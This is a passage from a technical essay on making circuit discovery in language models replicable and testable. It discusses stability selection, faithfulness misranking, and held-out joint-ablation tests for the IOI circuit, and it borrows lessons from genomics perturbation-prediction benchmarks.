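If one search returns a somewhat arbitrary circuit, it makes sense to run many searches and count how often each edge appears. Statisticians call this stability selection. They repeat a selection on resampled data and keep the items chosen most of the time. Researchers have tried versions of it in neural networks. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) treats an edge whose score has an unstable sign as probably noisy. *CIRCUS* (2026) compares circuits from 25 configurations of one search. It found that 625 edges, 2.5% of the total, appeared in all 25 circuits, and 73% appeared in fewer than half.

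The edges that a method selects most often are not always the most important ones. In *CIRCUS*, the rank correlation between how often an edge appeared and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. A biased method can also pick the same wrong edge every time. Selection frequencies show which findings would replicate, but ablation is still needed to show what the edges do.

For IOI, a replicable search could go as follows. The full procedure is a proposal, although others have tried most of its parts.

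1. Split the prompts by template. With 15 templates, use ten for the search and keep five for a final check.
2. Score the edges on about 100 pilot prompts. Use the means and standard deviations to choose a cutoff and estimate how many prompts the search needs.
3. Score every edge on every prompt in the full search set, and store the individual scores.
4. Draw ten templates with replacement, then draw prompts within each. Average the stored scores and select a circuit of a fixed size. Repeat this at least 100 times.
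5. Repeat the search with a different corruption, and with a different replacement value.
6. For each setting, report how often the search selected each edge, along with the circuit's size, its mean overlap and the overlap expected by chance.

The resampling in step 4 takes almost no compute with EAP, EAP-IG or CEAP because it reuses the stored scores, which are about 32 million numbers for 1,000 prompts and 32,491 edges. ACDC has to search again for each sample, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find 75 circuits. They recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select.

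The frequencies for different corruptions should stay separate, because each corruption asks a different question. The table gives invented results for three edges:

| Edge | Selected with three unrelated names | Selected with the two names swapped | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 to the output | 100% | 99% | Reliable under both corruptions |
| Head 5.5 to head 8.6 | 97% | 4% | Carries the signal that a name is repeated, which swapping the names preserves |
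| Head 6.1 to head 8.3 | 52% | 47% | Too close to the cutoff to settle with this sample |

Pooling the two columns would give the second and third edges frequencies of about 50% each, even though the search almost always included the second edge under one corruption and almost always excluded it under the other. More prompts might resolve the uncertainty about the third edge but would not change the interpretation of the second.

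## Testing a circuit on results it was not fitted to

Replication alone does not show that a circuit is right. A stricter test is to use the circuit to predict the results of experiments that were not used to find it. Geneticists have recently run similar tests on models of cells, and many of the models did worse than very simple rules.

### Predicting double perturbations in cells

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models, five of which were foundation models pretrained on the expression profiles of millions of cells. The data came from Norman and colleagues' CRISPRa experiment, which activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Each model trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the expression profiles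 for the other 62 pairs.

Two baselines used no data on pairs at all. The "no change" baseline predicts the expression of control cells whatever the perturbation. The additive baseline predicts

ŷ = yᴬ + yᴮ − y⁰,

where yᴬ and yᴮ are the profiles after activating each gene alone, y⁰ is the control profile, and expression is on a log scale. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

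The additive baseline can never predict an interaction, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the real ones. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, 5,035 differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain, at a false discovery rate of 5%. A model counted as predicting an interaction if its prediction was far enough from the additive one. None of the models predicted interactions better than the "no change" baseline.

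That baseline does well because most real interactions make the combined effect smaller. The two activations together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects in 2.3% of the combinations, and a larger one in only 0.6%. Predicting no change means predicting an effect smaller than the sum wherever the separate effects are large. The deep learning models mostly did the same. They rarely predicted a larger effect, and correct predictions of one were rarer still.

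A rebuttal, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argues that the problem was the scoring. It tested 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that common ones, such as the mean squared error, often could not separate a good prediction from an uninformative one. On measures that could, deep learning models beat the simplest baselines, and sometimes the additive one. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures fail because most genes barely respond to a given perturbation, so the genes that do respond have little effect on the score and a model can score well by predicting the average. Giving more weight to the genes that respond improved both the scoring and the training.

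In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk given after the rebuttal, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) list a strength and a weakness for each measure. For instance, scoring only the genes that change most emphasises the affected genes but leaves out every gene that should not have changed. Another measure, the share of real interactions that a model detects, is in their view both interpretable and relevant. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute as unresolved. The additive baseline is the part of this dispute most useful for circuits, because a model that cannot predict the effects of pairs better than this baseline has given no evidence that it captures how the parts work together.

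### Scores that reward what all perturbations share

Some scores are high because perturbed cells resemble one another. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions for genes whose perturbations were not in the models' training data. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from control cells. On all ten datasets, the three deep learning models scored lower than a baseline that predicted the average perturbed cell for every perturbation.

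In one cell line from the Replogle screen, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. Many knockdowns damage these cells' chromosomes, which makes the cells stop dividing. A model that has learned only this shared response will predict part of every knockdown's effect. Across the datasets, the size of the shared response correlated with the scores of two leading models, at 0.91 for one and 0.95 for the other.

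Viñas Torné and colleagues therefore measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells. Every method then scored low on unseen single genes. They also checked whether each prediction was closer to the profile of the right perturbation than to those of other perturbations, and the models barely beat the average-cell baseline. Scores in circuit research are likely to be inflated in the same way. Ablating six heads usually does more damage than ablating two, so a prediction based only on the number of heads would correlate with the results.

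### What counts as held out

A prediction of gene expression is easier to check than an inferred gene network, because nobody knows the true network. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) scored inferred networks on data from the Replogle screen in two ways. It compared their edges with databases of known interactions. It also measured how far knocking down gene A shifts the distribution of gene B's expression, for each predicted edge from A to B. Methods that used the perturbation data did no better than methods that used only unperturbed cells, although theory and synthetic tests both suggest they should.

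The journal version, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), reports that a public competition then produced methods that did gain from perturbation data. One of the two best, Mean Difference, ranks each edge from gene A to gene B by how much the average expression of B changes when A is knocked down. The benchmark's own score uses almost the same quantity, so the method's success on that score is unsurprising, though it also did well when compared with the databases. Both quantities are total effects, so both also give high scores to false edges between genes that are linked only indirectly.

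The preprint's data split also limits the test. It holds out 20% of the cells for each knockdown, so the held-out cells carry the same perturbations as the training cells. This checks whether an effect replicates, but not whether the network predicts the effects of new perturbations. Testing a circuit on new prompts with the same ablations has the same limit.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

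Circuit researchers often choose between circuits by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether this picks the better of two circuits of equal size. Each circuit gets two scores:

- **F**, its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. This is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, with activations outside the circuit replaced.
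- **Q**, its behaviour on 100 other prompts. This is usually how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, with the outside activations always taken from other prompts.

Faithfulness misranks a pair if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F.

The first experiment made alternative circuits without a search, by swapping parts of known circuits for parts outside them. When F also used activations from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in ordinary trained models, including IOI. On the task of completing a year with a later one, setting the outside activations to zero raised the rate to 53.4%, so choosing by faithfulness was no better than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit F ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

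The second experiment compared circuits from repeated runs of four search methods. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, the circuit with higher faithfulness was the worse one in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. But the misranked circuits were close in quality. The average loss from choosing the wrong one was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts, so chance may account for some of these cases. When activations were replaced with zeros, 38% to 44% of pairs were misranked, and the average loss for Edge-SP was nearly 12 points.

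Q is also measured under an intervention. A circuit with a higher Q works better when the activations around it come from other prompts, but it may not be a better account of the intact model. The 53.4% therefore shows that two interventions rank circuits differently, and doesn't establish which ranking is right.

The paper attributes the misranking to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still take input from outside it, so replacing the outside activations changes what they compute. To test this, the experimenters selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and recomputed F. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring the excluded inputs to about 5% of the receiving components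 was enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding activations can determine which circuit looks better. It is weaker evidence that they explain misranking in general, because the cases were selected and the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many rankings it overturns.

### Models with known mechanisms

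A more direct check is to search for circuits in a network whose mechanism is already known, such as a model compiled with Tracr. InterpBench is a set of small transformers that are built to contain a specified circuit but resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than Tracr models do. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, includes one model of this kind. For ordinary models, MIB has no true circuit to compare with, so it relies on faithfulness.

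Testing on models with known mechanisms is a good way to expose weak circuit-finding methods. On ten such models from InterpBench, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the full model on at least 99.7% of answers on average. Circuits from plain EAP averaged between 26% and 99.7%, depending on the model.

A search can find a circuit that agrees closely with the full model but is not the true circuit. In nine of the ten models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model slightly more often than the true circuit did, and in the tenth they tied. A search that optimises behaviour can exceed the true circuit's agreement by adding edges that happen to help. The list of true edges also depends on how one draws the graph. One InterpBench circuit has 30 listed edges, but reproducing its computation in the more detailed graph that edge searches use took 587 edges.

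Success on such models may also not carry over to ordinary ones. Compiled models have few interactions, so they hardly test how a method handles backup heads. When the search outputs are pooled, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench and 18.0% in ordinary trained models, but the tasks also differed.

Genomics has a similar gap between simulated and real cells. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods on both. On simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise, the best method scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On real melanoma cells, performance was unreliable. The methods did best with strong interventions, many samples and little noise. All three are easy to arrange in a neural network, so performance may drop less between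 designed and trained networks than between simulated and real cells.

If a method fails on a known circuit, researchers should fix the problem before using the method elsewhere, but success shows only that it can find mechanisms like the ones its designers built in.

### Traced circuits and real CRISPR data

Biologists can compare a circuit in a model of cells with the effects of real perturbations, a check that isn't available for language models. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes this comparison for circuits of sparse features in Geneformer and scGPT, another model trained on gene expression. Each feature has a list of the genes most associated with it. If ablating feature 1 lowered the activation of feature 2, Kendiukhov took this as a prediction that knocking down genes on the first list would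 lower the expression of genes on the second.

The Replogle screen measured the effects for 282,250 of the predicted gene pairs. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of them. The predicted and measured sizes had a rank correlation of 0.038, which is statistically significant with so many pairs but close to useless. Only 36 of the 599 knocked-down genes (6.0%) had predicted targets that included significantly more responsive genes than expected. About 30 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

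Even the 56.4% may overstate the agreement. Ablation lowered the target for 65% to 89% of the edges, depending on the model and data. As an invented example, if 80% of the predictions and 61% of the measured changes were decreases, unrelated predictions would agree with the measurements 57% of the time. Shuffling the predicted targets among the knocked-down genes would give a fairer baseline than 50%.

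Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes are expressed together, and not which gene drives which. But the comparison depends on several links, and any of them could have failed:

| Link | How to test it alone | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| From circuit to model | Predict how the model responds to new ablations | The circuit is a wrong account of the model |
| From model to cell | Simulate a knockdown in the model and compare its output with real cells | The model is wrong about cells |
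| From features to genes | Check that changing a gene in the input changes the features that list it | The circuit may be right, but the translation into gene pairs is not |

If a model is wrong about cells, even a perfect account of how it works would fail the CRISPR check. A poor account could also pass by luck, for example if it matched well-known biology that the model does not use.

Separate evidence suggests that the second link is weak. Geneformer was one of the models that failed to beat the additive baseline in the test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, though it was not designed for that task. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed predictions from four models, including Geneformer, into methods that infer gene networks, and reported that the predictions undermined recovery of the network. The low agreement with CRISPR data is therefore weak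 evidence about whether the tracing was accurate. Testing the first link requires only more ablations in the model.

### A held-out test for the IOI circuit

In a language model, the network itself is the object of study, so only the first link matters. Borrowing from genetics, researchers can test a circuit by predicting the effect of disabling several heads together and comparing the prediction with an additive baseline.

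In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, the effect of ablating two heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ablating S-Inhibition Head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating negative head 10.7 raises it by 1.25, so the additive baseline predicts a rise of 0.04 when both are ablated. But when head 8.6 is already ablated, ablating head 10.7 raises the logit difference by only 0.62, so ablating both lowers it by 0.59. A good account of the circuit should predict this drop from how the two heads are connected.

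Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. They did not score the circuit against an additive baseline. The following version is a proposal:

1. Use 500 prompts from the five templates kept out of the search. Ablate each of the 144 heads alone, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. With the intact runs, this takes 72,500 runs.
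2. Choose 300 sets of two to six heads. Take 100 sets at random, 100 from heads with the same proposed role, and 100 from heads whose roles feed one another. Leave out any set whose result helped to build the circuit, or is already published.
3. Record the circuit's prediction for every set before measuring any of them.
4. Ablate each set in the full model, which takes another 150,000 runs.
5. Compare the errors of the circuit's predictions with those of the baselines.

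A list of edges does not predict a number by itself. One way to get a number is to run the circuit alone, with everything outside it replaced, and measure the interaction among the heads in the set. The predicted cost of ablating set C in the full model is then

predicted cost(C) = Σ cost(h) + I_circuit(C),

where the sum adds the measured costs of ablating each head h alone, and I_circuit is the interaction in the isolated circuit. Heads outside the circuit add no interaction. The circuit and the additive baseline thus start from the same single-head costs, and any difference between them comes from the wiring. Running the circuit in isolation does bring back context distortion. A researcher could instead write down a rule in advance, such as that head 10.2 takes over only when the Name Movers are missing.

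A simple score is

skill = 1 − Σ (predicted cost − measured cost)² / Σ (additive cost − measured cost)²,

where both sums run over the held-out sets. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as the additive ones, and negative for worse ones. The table gives invented results for three pairs of heads:

| | Measured cost | Additive prediction | Same guess for every pair | Circuit's prediction |
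|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two backups | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Two heads in series | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Two unrelated heads | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 3.89 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Skill | | 0 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The circuit's predictions are the most accurate, but guessing 1.1 every time also beats the additive baseline by a wide margin. The real test should therefore include a baseline that predicts the average effect for sets of the same size, calculated from sets outside the test. Another useful baseline is a random circuit with the same number of heads in each layer. For sets of three or more heads, a third baseline would add the measured pairwise interactions to the single-head effects, to show whether the circuit predicts anything beyond pairs.

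The three groups of sets need separate scores because an average over mostly random sets could hide failures on the others. Additive predictions often work well for random sets, as COAR's results showed. The published IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' test on random heads but failed it on heads chosen to expose a gap.

It would also help to score interactions as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did. Researchers would rank the sets by how far the circuit's prediction lies from the additive prediction, then count how many of the top-ranked sets actually interact by more than a threshold chosen in advance. This shows whether they can use the circuit to choose which combinations to test, even if it predicts the sizes of the interactions poorly.

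A purely statistical model might also pass this test. ProxySPEX, for example, can learn to predict the effects of joint ablations from thousands of random examples, without any account of what the heads do. The circuit should therefore have to match such a model with fewer measurements, or beat it on kinds of sets of heads missing from the model's training data.

The errors can also help a researcher correct the circuit. If they are concentrated in sets that contain several Name Movers, the circuit probably lacks a backup head or gives one the wrong role. The next test of the corrected circuit will need new combinations, because the old ones were used to correct it.
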